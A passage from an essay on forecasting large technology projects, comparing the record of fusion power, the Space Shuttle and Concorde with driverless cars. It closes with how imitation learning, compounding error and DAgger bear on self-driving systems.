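| IV: accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effective effort | around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going slowly saves nothing overall, because a slow programme pays its running costs for more years.

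The government chose a slower pace than ERDA's aggressive plan. That plan called for $755 million in 1982, and Congress provided the equivalent of about $320 million. From 1978 to 1998, by Rowberg's figures, Congress appropriated about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29% of the plan's total. The 1980 law set a date, but Congress never provided the money to meet it. In 1995 Congress cut the budget sharply and told the department to concentrate on science, which left the programme much like Level I.

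Dean chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan and later ran an association that promotes fusion, so he is partisan, but the budget record supports him. He believes that magnetic fusion would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if the government had built a compact machine it was considering around 1990. One expert on Gizmodo's panel still held that progress is proportional to funding.

The reply is right about the 1976 dates. A forecast of what a given budget will achieve by a given year is not tested if the money never comes, so the aggressive plan's 1998 date is little evidence of how well fusion physicists estimate.

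Budget cuts don't excuse the rest of the forecasting record. Bhabha and Bishop attached no budget to their predictions. Such cuts are also a common setback, so someone who wants to know when fusion will arrive needs a forecast of its funding too.

### Forecasts that did get their money

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that fusion's scientific feasibility could be shown by 1980 with adequate funding. Congress then raised the programme's budget more than sixfold after inflation between 1972 and 1978, though the commission may have had still more in mind. The large machines started with this money came close to energy break-even only in the 1990s, and no tokamak has yet reached it.

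Laser fusion is a cleaner test because the American military kept funding it as part of its weapons research. In 2004, while the National Ignition Facility, a multi-billion-dollar laser in California, was under construction, Dean reported that its builders aimed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. They finished the laser in 2009, but a campaign aimed at ignition ended in 2012 without achieving it. The facility achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when a shot delivering 2.05 megajoules released 3.15 megajoules. Despite continued funding, ignition took 18 years from the time of Dean's report, three times the forecast of about six.

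Even then, the laser had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver two. A shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules, about enough to run a kettle for an hour. A power plant would need to do much better, several times a second, with a far more efficient laser.

ITER is a less clear-cut case, because seven partners fund it and the US Congress has sometimes withheld the US share. When the partners signed the agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in about 2016. In 2024 ITER's managers moved the start of research to 2034 and delayed the first deuterium–tritium runs from 2035 to 2039, partly because of faults in very large components already delivered. The new plan starts with a more complete machine, so the 2016 and 2034 dates are not exactly comparable. But 20 years have passed since the partners made their ten-year forecast, and ITER will not generate electricity even when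 it works.

Lack of money probably explains much of the delay to a demonstration plant, but it does not explain the delays in the physics, which also occurred in funded projects.

### Private companies and their dates

Much of the money now comes from investors. Private funding reached a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026). *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that three of the best-known firms, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Helion Energy and TAE Technologies, say they will deliver commercial plants by the early 2030s. If they do, fusion will arrive sooner than the scientists in Takeda's sample expected.

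Most of these dates are still in the future, but some earlier ones have passed. Helion once said that its Polaris prototype would produce net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company now speaks only of "demonstrating electricity from fusion", a goal that even a small amount of electricity would meet. Helion also used to predict on its website that its first commercial plant, which is to supply Microsoft, would produce electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" in that year, without defining them, and an executive has said that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030.

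The plasma physicists Timothée Nicolas and Karl Lackner published papers in 2026 arguing that Helion's approach would probably lose more energy than it gains, or that it depends on fuel conditions that a power plant could not maintain. Helion replies that it can recover energy far more efficiently than they assume, and before the fuel cools.

In 2021, Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected SPARC, the tokamak it is building, to reach net fusion energy by 2025. In August 2026, Shankland was still explaining on the company's website why SPARC would be the next machine to do so (*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026). The company has published detailed designs for the power plant planned to follow SPARC. Gibney reports that some researchers want results from an operating reactor before they trust the predictions.

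Start-ups have a reason to name early dates. Helion reached a valuation of $15.5 billion by promising to commercialise fusion years ahead of its competitors, and an estimate in the 2040s would have attracted fewer investors. Start-ups' dates should therefore be corrected more than a university laboratory's, though this doesn't show that any company misled anyone. A slip of a year or two on a five-year promise is modest by fusion's standards.

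### A late result and no product

Fusion forecasts failed at an earlier stage than forecasts for disappointing products usually do. The forecasters were waiting for a physical result, and did not know how large a machine it would take or how the plasma would behave inside it. That result came 67 years after Bhabha's speech, in a laser built for weapons research. As of December 2026, no experiment has made more electricity than its facility uses. No company has sold fusion power, so there is also no evidence about whether it would be profitable.

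## The Space Shuttle and Concorde: machines that flew and missed their targets

Fusion power has yet to supply any electricity, but the Space Shuttle and Concorde both worked. Their backers misjudged how much the machines would cost and how many customers they would attract, and the Shuttle's backers also misjudged how often and how safely it would fly.

### The case for fifty flights a year

NASA first planned the Shuttle as a ferry to a series of space stations. When President Nixon rejected the stations, the agency justified the Shuttle as a way to save money instead. It argued that if one reusable vehicle launched every American satellite, including military and commercial ones, each launch would be cheap and the savings would repay the development cost. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the second Shuttle disaster,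 meeting all this demand would take about 50 flights a year. At the start of 1972, NASA's leaders told the White House that they could develop the Shuttle for $5.15 billion and then fly it at $7.7 million per flight.

Heiss and Morgenstern (1972), economists at the consultancy Mathematica, studied the Shuttle's economics for NASA in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*. They considered two programmes for 1979 to 1990, one of 514 flights (43 a year) and one of 624 (52 a year). Discounting future costs and savings by 10% a year, they calculated that 25 to 30 flights a year would repay the investment. That looked easy to reach, because American launches from 1964 to 1969 had been equivalent to about 61 Shuttle flights a year.

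Most of the expected savings were to come from reusing satellites rather than from the launches. Shuttle crews would bring satellites home, and engineers would refurbish them for 30% to 40% of their original cost and launch them again. This rarely happened. The NASA study *Space Shuttle Operations and Infrastructure* (McCleskey, 2005) lists about 491 tonnes of non-military cargo that Shuttles left in space up to 2001, and only about 32 tonnes that they retrieved.

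Congress's auditors had doubts at the time. GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) noted that NASA had raised its forecast from 581 flights to 779 in about a year, and its expected saving over ordinary rockets from $5.2 billion to $16 billion. It warned that the number of flights might be harder to predict than the cost of the hardware. With costs discounted at 10%, the Shuttle would have cost slightly more by 1990 than the rockets already in use, even if it flew 581 times. NASA replied that economics was not the main justification for the Shuttle.

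### What the Shuttle did

The Shuttle first launched in April 1981 instead of March 1978. Counting from Nixon's approval in January 1972, that took about 1.5 times as long as planned. Development cost 15% more than estimated, after adjusting for inflation, well below the 60% average overrun for aerospace projects in Flyvbjerg's collection.

The forecasts that failed were those for operating the Shuttle. Its busiest year was 1985, when it flew nine times. By the end of 1990 it had made 38 flights, compared with 514 in the smaller of the Mathematica programmes. NASA retired it in 2011 after 135 flights, an average of four or five a year. Two of those flights killed their crews of seven. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003.

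*Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011) gives the spending figures that Pielke and Radford Byerly published in *Nature* that year. In 2010 dollars, the programme had cost more than $192 billion by the end of 2010. A launch in the operational years, from 1982, cost about $1.2 billion on average, or about $1.5 billion including development. By Pielke's price index, the $7.7 million per flight promised in 1971 dollars is about $34 million in 2010 dollars, so an operational flight cost roughly 35 times the forecast.

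How far the Shuttle missed its cost target depends on which costs are counted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that a mission in 1985 cost seven times the forecast, based on an official figure of about $140 million. Dividing all of that year's Shuttle spending by its nine flights gives about $350 million per mission, so the official figure evidently left out much of the programme's overhead.

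Most of the excess cost per flight came from the low flight rate. Between 1991 and 2010 NASA spent about $4.7 billion a year on the Shuttle and flew it 4.7 times a year, or about $1 billion a flight. If NASA had flown it 50 times a year for the same money, each flight would have cost $94 million, still nearly three times the forecast. More flights would have raised total spending, so the part of the excess not due to the low flight rate is larger than this.

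Pielke and Byerly had made their own forecast about 20 years earlier, using the Shuttle's first eight years of flights and spending instead of NASA's plans. They expected eight flights a year at about $800 million each. They overestimated both the number of flights and yearly spending. These errors partly cancelled, so with some luck their forecast came within about 25% of the actual cost per flight.

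### Why each flight took months to prepare

The orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, launched with a disposable fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. In 1975 NASA expected to need ten working days to prepare a returned orbiter for its next flight. By the end of 1985 the average was 67 days. McCleskey reports that in later years preparing the whole vehicle typically took 126 days.

One reason the Shuttle missed its targets was heat. An orbiter re-entered the atmosphere at around 17,500 miles an hour, protected by about 30,000 tiles. On the first mission, *Columbia* lost 16 tiles, and 148 others were damaged. McCleskey analysed the work for eight launches in 1997 and counted about 1,700 tasks per flight for the orbiter alone. Unplanned repairs were the largest category, at nearly 30% of the task time. More than a third of that time went on heat-management systems, which include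 the tiles. These figures exclude work in the separate tile and engine workshops.

The main engines were the second reason. Their designers had aimed for a life of 55 missions, but by 1986 technicians were replacing one high-pressure pump every three or four missions and another every five or six. The physicist Richard Feynman, who studied the engines for the *Challenger* inquiry, blamed the way NASA had developed them. Makers of aircraft engines usually test the materials first, then the parts, then the whole engine, so they find most faults while the faults are still cheap to fix. NASA built the whole Shuttle engine at once, with little preliminary work on the parts. When turbine blades cracked, engineers had to look for the cause in a complete engine, and a simple fix could mean redesigning the whole engine.

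Other difficulties began with the bargains NASA made to get the project approved. NASA needed to carry military satellites to reach 50 flights a year, and the Defense Department wanted a 60-foot cargo bay and the ability to return to the launch site after a single polar orbit. The Earth turns during that orbit, so the orbiter would have to manoeuvre 1,100 miles to the east on its way down. This required large delta wings and tougher heat protection.

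Budget limits forced further changes. Heiss and Morgenstern estimated that a fully reusable design would cost $12.8 billion, including launch sites and a small companion vehicle for higher orbits, and that each flight would cost only $4.6 million. In 1971 the White House budget office told NASA to expect no more than $5 billion over five years. NASA switched to a partly reusable design that was cheaper to develop but more expensive to fly, and chose solid-fuel boosters largely because they cost less to develop. It also left out a crew escape system because it expected the Shuttle to be far safer than any earlier spacecraft.

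Keeping the Shuttle flying took 35,000 people, according to Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011). That is nearly 8,000 people for each flight in an average year.

Sceptics can fairly say that engineers underestimated the difficulty of the Shuttle's tiles and engines, but NASA chose the wings and boosters to satisfy the military and the budget office. Heiss and Morgenstern had explained in their study that most of the savings on development would raise operating costs later.

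### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman served on the commission that President Reagan appointed to investigate the *Challenger* accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that people in the programme put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

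The engineers had evidence from nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, found that 121 of them had failed, or 1 in 25. Many of those failures were early flights of new designs, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. This is the outside view again, with past rockets as the reference class.

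NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had no crew. They argued that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Feynman found the same reasoning in the decisions to launch. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and hot gas had eroded the rings on some flights before a joint failed and destroyed *Challenger*. On one earlier flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

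NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing two or more would have been 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and NASA redesigned the booster joint after 1986, so the risk was not constant. The record is compatible with a risk anywhere from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 550 per flight, which includes the engineers' figure and excludes the managers' by a wide margin.

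### Who the optimists were

Feynman found that the engineers who worked on the Shuttle's hardware forecast its safety realistically, while their managers gave an extravagant figure. This counts against the simple claim that engineers are the optimists. He suggested that the managers may have wanted to assure the government of success so that money kept coming, which would be strategic misrepresentation. Alternatively, he suggested, they may have sincerely believed their figure, in which case they were hardly communicating with their engineers.

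Something similar had happened with the cost forecasts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that many officials, particularly in the White House budget office, knew that NASA's economic studies were too optimistic. In 1974 David Baker argued in *Flight International* that NASA's stated cost per pound could not be right. The Space Review says his criticism "proved to be highly accurate".

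NASA told GAO's 1973 auditors that it expected to lose at most one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights. The auditors checked this against the loss records of other aircraft, scaled to a programme of 581 flights, though the comparisons were imperfect. The records of airliners and of the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, implied one or two losses, and the record of the F-111, a military jet, implied about twelve. At its actual loss rate, NASA would have lost eight or nine orbiters in 581 flights.

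But not all engineers were cautious. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, put the risk of engine failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA engineers at the Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer put it at 1 or 2 in 100. The manufacturer's estimate was therefore 100 to 200 times lower than the independent engineer's.

Engineers were also optimistic about cost. In 1970 Max Hunter of the aerospace company Lockheed suggested that 95 flights a year would cut the cost of each to about $350,000, according to T. A. Heppenheimer's NASA history, *The Space Shuttle Decision*. In 1985 a NASA paper on preparing the Shuttle for flight predicted that the programme would "achieve and exceed" its cost objectives. It based this on the fall in turnaround times, but they were still several times longer than planned.

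The accuracy of the forecasts seems to have depended on whether the forecasters had a record of failures to look at and something to gain from ignoring it. Shuttle engineers had seen cracked blades and eroded seals, and their estimates of risk reflected it. When NASA forecast the ten-day turnaround, nobody had ever prepared a reusable spacecraft for a second flight, and the agency needed a short turnaround to justify the project. The Shuttle is therefore stronger evidence against forecasts that promoters make before operations begin than against forecasts from people who are counting failures in a working system.

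### Concorde's rising cost

Britain and France agreed by treaty in 1962 to develop a supersonic airliner together. Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament, lists the official estimates of the total development cost made as the work went on.

| Date of estimate | At the prices of the time | At 1962 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | £150–170 million | £150–170 million |
| 1964 | £275 million | £250 million |
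| January 1970 | £730 million | £478 million |
| October 1970 | £825 million | £523 million |
| December 1973 | £1,065 million | £575 million |

The final figure for Concorde's development was £1,126 million, according to Hansard (1981). Inflation accounts for more than half of the increase up to 1973. After adjusting for inflation, development still cost about three and a half times the first estimate, a much worse overrun than the Shuttle's.

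A British government history blog, *Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on* (2019), implies an even larger overrun, comparing a final cost of over £1.3 billion with an original estimate of £70 million. That estimate is about half the one in Hansard, so it may be Britain's share alone.

Concorde's schedule slipped too. In May 1967 the manufacturers planned the first flight for February 1968, but it took place in March 1969. Airline service began in January 1976, three years late according to the blog. It was about five years later than the 1971 date listed in a CIA report on supersonic airliners (1967), a slip ratio of about 2.

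The Concorde treaty between Britain and France had no provision for cancellation. The British had welcomed this as a way to hold France to the deal, but it also bound Britain. When costs rose, the Cabinet discussed Concorde's future at length and put off any decision to withdraw.

### Sales forecasts and options

British and French industry officials projected a market for 350 Concordes by 1980, according to Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015). They added that sales could be up to 40% lower if the aircraft could not fly supersonically over land because of the sonic boom, a shock wave that people below hear as a bang. *Supersonic Civil Aviation*, a 1966 newspaper article, reports a forecast by A. E. Russell of the British Aircraft Corporation, one of Concorde's makers, that 200 could be in service by 1975.

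Concorde's makers built 20 aircraft, including prototypes and pre-production models. Fourteen entered airline service, seven each with British Airways and Air France. The forecasters had correctly named the sonic boom as a risk, but even the reduced forecast of 210 was 15 times the number that entered service.

For years the order book had seemed to support the forecasts, but most of it consisted of options, which were reservations that airlines could drop. In December 1972, 12 airlines held 48 options, in addition to the nine firm orders from the British and French national carriers (Hansard, 1972). Middle East Airlines had paid a deposit of £150,000 for two aircraft, when a single Concorde cost tens of millions of dollars. Airlines could take options just to avoid falling behind if a rival bought the plane, so the options were weak evidence that they would pay for it.

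Pan American, which others expected to lead the way, gave up its options on 31 January 1973. Going by the dates in Heritage Concorde's *Concorde orders and options*, eight of the 12 airlines had withdrawn by the end of April.

### Why the airlines refused

Most of the airlines with options on Concorde pulled out about six months before the oil crisis began in October 1973. The crisis probably ended any hope that they would come back, but people often blame it for the withdrawals themselves, and the London Review of Books' *Love that bird* calls the rising price of fuel the "last straw" for these airlines.

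Fuel was a factor in Pan American's decision because its managers expected prices to rise. They calculated that Concorde burned two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Concorde also cost five to six times as much per seat. Its makers were asking $46 million, including spares, for an aircraft with 108 to 128 seats, while a 747 with 375 seats cost $25 million. Pan American thought it might have to charge up to 20% more than the first-class fare for a flight that saved three hours across the Atlantic. The airline had also lost $150 million since 1968.

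Noise restricted Concorde's routes. The United States barred civil aircraft from flying supersonically over its territory in 1973, and other countries had similar rules, so Concorde could use its speed only over oceans and thinly populated land. It was also loud at take-off, and New York granted landing rights only after a long dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *NASP's Cost to Soar Beyond SST* lists just three American cities where the aircraft could land.

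Although some airlines thought Concorde's economics were hopeless, Asad Nasr, general manager of Middle East Airlines, calculated that it would make a profit between Beirut and New York with 52% of its seats full at first-class fares. He remembered critics making the same complaints about fuel and cost when the first jets appeared, and they had been wrong. Still, he wanted other airlines to fly Concorde first, and a clause releasing him from the contract if American airports refused it.

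Some people saw from the start that Concorde's cost would be a problem. Each aircraft would cost an estimated £6 million, three times as much as a Boeing 707, according to a history page from San José State University. Lord Brabazon said that space beckoned with "the three brass balls of the pawnbroker", in reply to the aviation minister, who had said that it beckoned with a golden finger.

### Technical and commercial failure

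Concorde met its main technical aim. Its makers had promised an airliner that could carry a stated load a stated distance while cruising at twice the speed of sound, and by early 1971 test flights had nearly proved that it could. *Selling the Concorde* (1971), an article in an engineering journal, concluded that the makers could now turn the airlines' options into firm orders, but two years later most of the options had gone.

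A machine fails technically if it cannot do what its designers specified, and commercially if it can but customers will not pay what it costs. The British and French public did not recover even the cost of building Concorde, let alone developing it. British manufacturers spent £368 million on production up to the end of 1979 and received £147 million, and the French recovered a little under half of their outlay. The net cost to the British public alone was £849 million by the end of 1980, or £2,007 million at 1979 prices, according to Hansard (1981).

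The two kinds of failure can share a cause. Engineers knew how to make Concorde fast, but its speed brought the sonic boom, high fuel use and small cabin that put airlines off. More time in development would not have removed the boom.

The Shuttle is harder to classify. It reached orbit and came back, but it missed its engineering targets for engine life and turnaround, which largely explains its high cost. Demand was never properly tested. At the end of 1985 NASA had 44 commercial orders waiting, more than it could fly in several years. After *Challenger*, Reagan took commercial satellites off the Shuttle, and the Defense Department moved most of its payloads to ordinary rockets.

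The table compares what the backers of each machine forecast with what happened.

| | Space Shuttle | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| Physical result | Met: it reached orbit and flew again. Missed on turnaround: 67 days in 1985, against a forecast of 10 working days | Met: it cruised at twice the speed of sound with passengers |
| Schedule | First launch three years late | In service three to five years late, depending on the forecast |
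| Cost | Development 15% over; each operational flight about 35 times the forecast | Development about 3.5 times the forecast after inflation |
| Safety | Two orbiters lost in 135 flights, against a forecast of at most one in 1,000 | One fatal crash, in 2000, during 27 years of service |
| Demand | 38 flights by the end of 1990, against a forecast of 514 to 624; limited by how often it could fly | 14 in airline service, against forecasts of 200 to 350; limited by lack of buyers |

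## What a human driver gives to developers

Critics object to all three comparisons because about a billion people already drive cars. This objection combines three ways that human drivers help developers. A human driver is an **existence proof**, a working example that shows something is possible but not how or when engineers can build it. Drivers also provide examples to copy and a standard for judging the machine.

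The older projects had some of these advantages too. Military pilots had flown faster than sound since 1947, and ordinary rockets were already reaching orbit when NASA designed the Shuttle.

| Project | Working example beforehand | Performance to record and copy | Standard to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | The Sun, the hydrogen bomb | None | Price of electricity from other plants |
| Space Shuttle | Ordinary rockets, experimental rocket planes | Parts of the task only | Cost and reliability of ordinary rockets |
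| Concorde | Military supersonic aircraft | Parts of the task only | Cost per seat of slower jets |
| Driverless cars | Human drivers | The whole task, on the same roads | Human crash rates and the cost of a driver |

Only the car developers could record a person doing the whole task, so the objection depends mostly on how useful those recordings are. Human drivers also show that the task is possible, and this point has had more publicity, largely because Tesla designed its cars around it.

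### What an existence proof proves

Elon Musk, who runs the electric-car maker Tesla, argues that a car needs only cameras and neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples), because people drive with eyes and a brain. Fox Business' *Tesla's Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet* quotes him describing roads as "designed for biological neural nets with optical imagers". He said a car with eight cameras would have eyes in the back of its head and would end up driving better than the best human.

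Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, had made the same case at a company event in 2019. According to Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, he reminded his audience that they had driven there without "shooting lasers" out of their eyes. Signs and traffic lights are also made for people to see, so in his view cameras can pick up the information that matters.

If people can drive safely by looking, then what they see contains enough information to drive by, and some computation turns it into good steering. This doesn't establish how large that computation is, how to find it, or whether a computer small enough for a car can run it. Musk himself called self-driving one of the hardest technical problems ever and thought it would require solving a significant part of artificial intelligence.

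Tasks that people find easy can be hard to automate, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that humans evolved to be excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly. Driving may therefore be as hard to automate as engineering or science, even though far more people can do it. On this view, the fact that a billion people drive is poor evidence of how much work remains for programmers.

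An existence proof raises a forecast by removing the chance that the task is impossible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that a task is impossible for machines, and a 40% chance that engineers will manage it within ten years if it is possible. Her overall chance of success within ten years is 75% of 40%, or 30%. If she then becomes certain that the task is possible, her forecast rises to 40%, but her beliefs about speed stay the same.

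### The Sun and the birds

The astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that the Sun ran on hydrogen turning into helium, 102 years before the laser ignition of 2022. The Sun was a poor model for engineers because its gravity holds the plasma in, which no machine on Earth can imitate, and its core burns so slowly that a cubic metre gives off only a few hundred watts.

Birds were a better model. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, published a study of their flight in 1889 and then flew gliders with curved wings like theirs. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to keep their balance by twisting their wing tips, and in 1903 he and his brother flew a powered aircraft whose wings twisted. But people had been watching birds for thousands of years by then, and the inventors who copied the flapping failed. The Wrights also had a light petrol engine and results from their own wind-tunnel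 tests.

A working example can speed engineers up if they can find out how it works and have the means to build something similar. Engineers can observe what human drivers do in great detail, but they know much less about how the brain does it.

Brooks has also used the history of flight to argue against predictions that AI will reach human-level intelligence within a few decades. He compares AI research since 1956 to flight in balloons, tethered kites and gliders, with powered flight still to come. He admits that he doubted the predictions before he found the analogy. Sceptics who cite fusion and critics who cite human drivers could have done the same, which is a good reason to look at details instead of resemblances.

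Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told The Michigan Engineer that full autonomy is "the software equivalent of putting a human on the moon". NASA had no example to copy when it did that, yet it met the deadline President Kennedy set in 1961, so lacking an example does not always make a project late.

### Cameras alone

Dolgov answered Tesla's argument, without naming the company, in a talk to start-up founders in the summer of 2026. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports that he accepted human drivers as a "proof of existence" for driving by eye. He called cameras a very reasonable choice for a developer who wants to roughly match human performance or build a driver-assistance product. But he said that for a car that drives alone and far more safely than people do, weak sensing produces a safety curve that "flattens out way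 too early".

Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and **lidar**, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Cameras depend on outside light, so darkness and glare degrade them, while lidar and radar send out their own signals. Dolgov showed an example from a Phoenix dust storm in which the camera image was nearly blank but the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, a car with a tree branch stuck to it used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo executive, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that if the sensors miss something, "the AI can't do much".

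Miller adds that people don't drive by sight alone. They hear sirens, feel the tyres lose their grip, and read other people's faces and gestures. Human eyes also have separate cells for dim light, and he judges that cameras still cannot match them at night. Cameras have to estimate distance by comparing images taken from two viewpoints or a moment apart, so they may take longer than lidar to judge the distance to a stopped car that appears over a hill. The "eyes and a brain" in Musk's argument are better equipment than a Tesla's cameras and computer, so the existence of human drivers doesn't prove that the Tesla's equipment is enough.

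Tesla's other argument is cost. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" partly because it was expensive. By Miller's figures, a Waymo car in 2019 may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's cameras and computer added perhaps $2,000. The gap has narrowed since, because lidar prices have fallen. An early automotive unit cost upwards of $75,000 in 2007, and some sold for around $500 by 2020.

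Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Waymo is ahead so far, having driven 220 million miles with no human driver by the summer of 2026, while Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 in about a year of service. But Waymo began in 2009, uses detailed maps and prepares each city in advance, so its lead doesn't prove that relying on cameras is holding Tesla back. Other companies have mostly avoided Tesla's position. Mobileye, which supplies carmakers, designed a robotaxi that can drive on cameras alone or on lidar and radar alone, so that each system can cover for the other. Wayve, a British start-up that, like Tesla, trains networks to turn video directly into driving commands, doesn't insist on using only cameras.

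### How good the machine has to be

Dolgov's reply applies to more than the choice of sensors, because it implies that the value of the human example depends on how safe the car is meant to be. A car that always drove like an alert, sober and experienced person would be safer than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. Human drivers therefore show that driving somewhat more safely than average is possible, but not that a car can be many times safer, since nobody drives that well over millions of miles.

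Human drivers give developers a standard. Developers can compare crashes per mile for people and machines, and a regulator can ask for the comparison. Fusion physicists also had a target number, the triple product, but knowing it did not tell them how to reach it. The bigger benefit is commercial, because a robotaxi company sells a service that people already buy, whereas Concorde's makers had to find enough passengers who would pay extra for speed.

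The standard can also rise. Miller thinks the public's real choice is between robotaxis that are as safe as human drivers and robotaxis that are safer. If people accept only the safer kind, developers will have to go beyond matching a human driver, and they will have no example to follow past that point.

### Learning to drive by copying

Copying is where driverless cars differ most from the older projects. In **imitation learning**, developers train a machine to reproduce recorded human behaviour. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, works like this:

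1. A person drives while a computer stores, several times a second, the situation (camera images, speed, the positions of other vehicles) and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals.
2. A neural network receives each recorded situation and produces an action of its own.
3. The computer scores the difference between the network's action and the driver's.
4. The computer changes the network's internal settings slightly to lower the average score, and repeats the process over the whole collection of recordings.
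5. Developers put the network in a car, or a simulated one, and let its actions control the vehicle.

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) writes the average score as

average error = (1 ÷ *N*) × the sum of ℓ(π(*s*), *a*) over all *N* recorded moments

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the driver's action, π(*s*) is the network's action in that situation, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the two.

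Developers can train a driving system on recordings of human drivers without labelling the right action by hand, because the recording already shows what the driver did. In a 2021 talk, Waymo researcher Drago Anguelov said some other areas of robotics lack this advantage, since every test drive also records the people driving nearby. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) describes imitation learning as the mainstream industrial approach to automated driving and says it produces smoother driving than hand-written rules do. Fusion researchers have never had a recording of a working fusion power plant to train on.

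### Why small errors grow

A network can reproduce recorded driving almost perfectly and still drive badly. Suppose it steers slightly too far to the left. The car is soon a little off-centre, in a position the careful human driver seldom took. The recordings contain few examples from there, so the network's next action is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further into unfamiliar positions. Engineers call the mismatch between situations in training and on the road **covariate shift**, and the growing drift **compounding error**. Each steering error changes the position from which the car must continue, whereas a translation program that gets one sentence wrong can often start the next afresh.

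According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the network errs with probability ε on situations like the recorded ones, the gap between its performance and the human driver's over a drive with *H* decisions can grow in proportion to ε × *H*².

The square arises because a longer drive has both more moments at which an error can happen and more time afterwards for things to go wrong, and the two multiply. If a car makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a million wrong, a ten-minute drive has 6,000 decisions and a 0.6% chance of an error. In the worst case, the car never recovers from that error and every later decision is wrong too. An error comes on average halfway through, with 3,000 decisions still to go, so the expected number of wrong decisions is 0.006 × 3,000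 = 18. Without the knock-on effect it would be 0.006.

Doubling the drive to twenty minutes doubles both the chance of an error and the damage it does, so the expected number rises from 18 to 72.

In the worst case, the errors of a system trained to copy a human driver grow with the square of the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this to the system being unable to get back on track after a mistake. Real roads are usually more forgiving, with lane markings and a clear view of where the car should be. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that many experimenters have observed compounding error, but that some of the gains from the usual remedies may come from something other than the length of the task. The theory still explains why a good score on recorded driving is weak evidence of ability. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous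 Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, treats such a score as necessary but not sufficient. The experiment started with a tiny set of recorded drives and moved to systematically generated routes to see how wider coverage changed the car's behaviour.

### Teaching a machine to recover

The obvious remedy is to show the network what to do when it has gone wrong. In 2011, Ross and his colleagues published a method for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016) describes a cycle in which the network drives, an expert supplies the correct action for the situations it got into, and the developers add those corrections to the training data, retrain the network and let it drive again.

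According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), DAgger replaces *H*² in the formula with μ × *H*, where μ measures the loss from one mistake if an expert takes over afterwards. If an expert would need two seconds, or 20 decisions, to undo an error in the ten-minute example, the expected loss falls from 18 to 0.000001 × 20 × 6,000 = 0.12.

The improvement then depends on μ, which is small when a good driver can easily correct the mistake, as when a car has drifted 20 centimetres. If the car has failed to see a child step into the road, the mistake may be impossible to correct, and in that case μ is enormous and the improvement vanishes. This is probably why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that being able to consult the expert does not help in the worst case.

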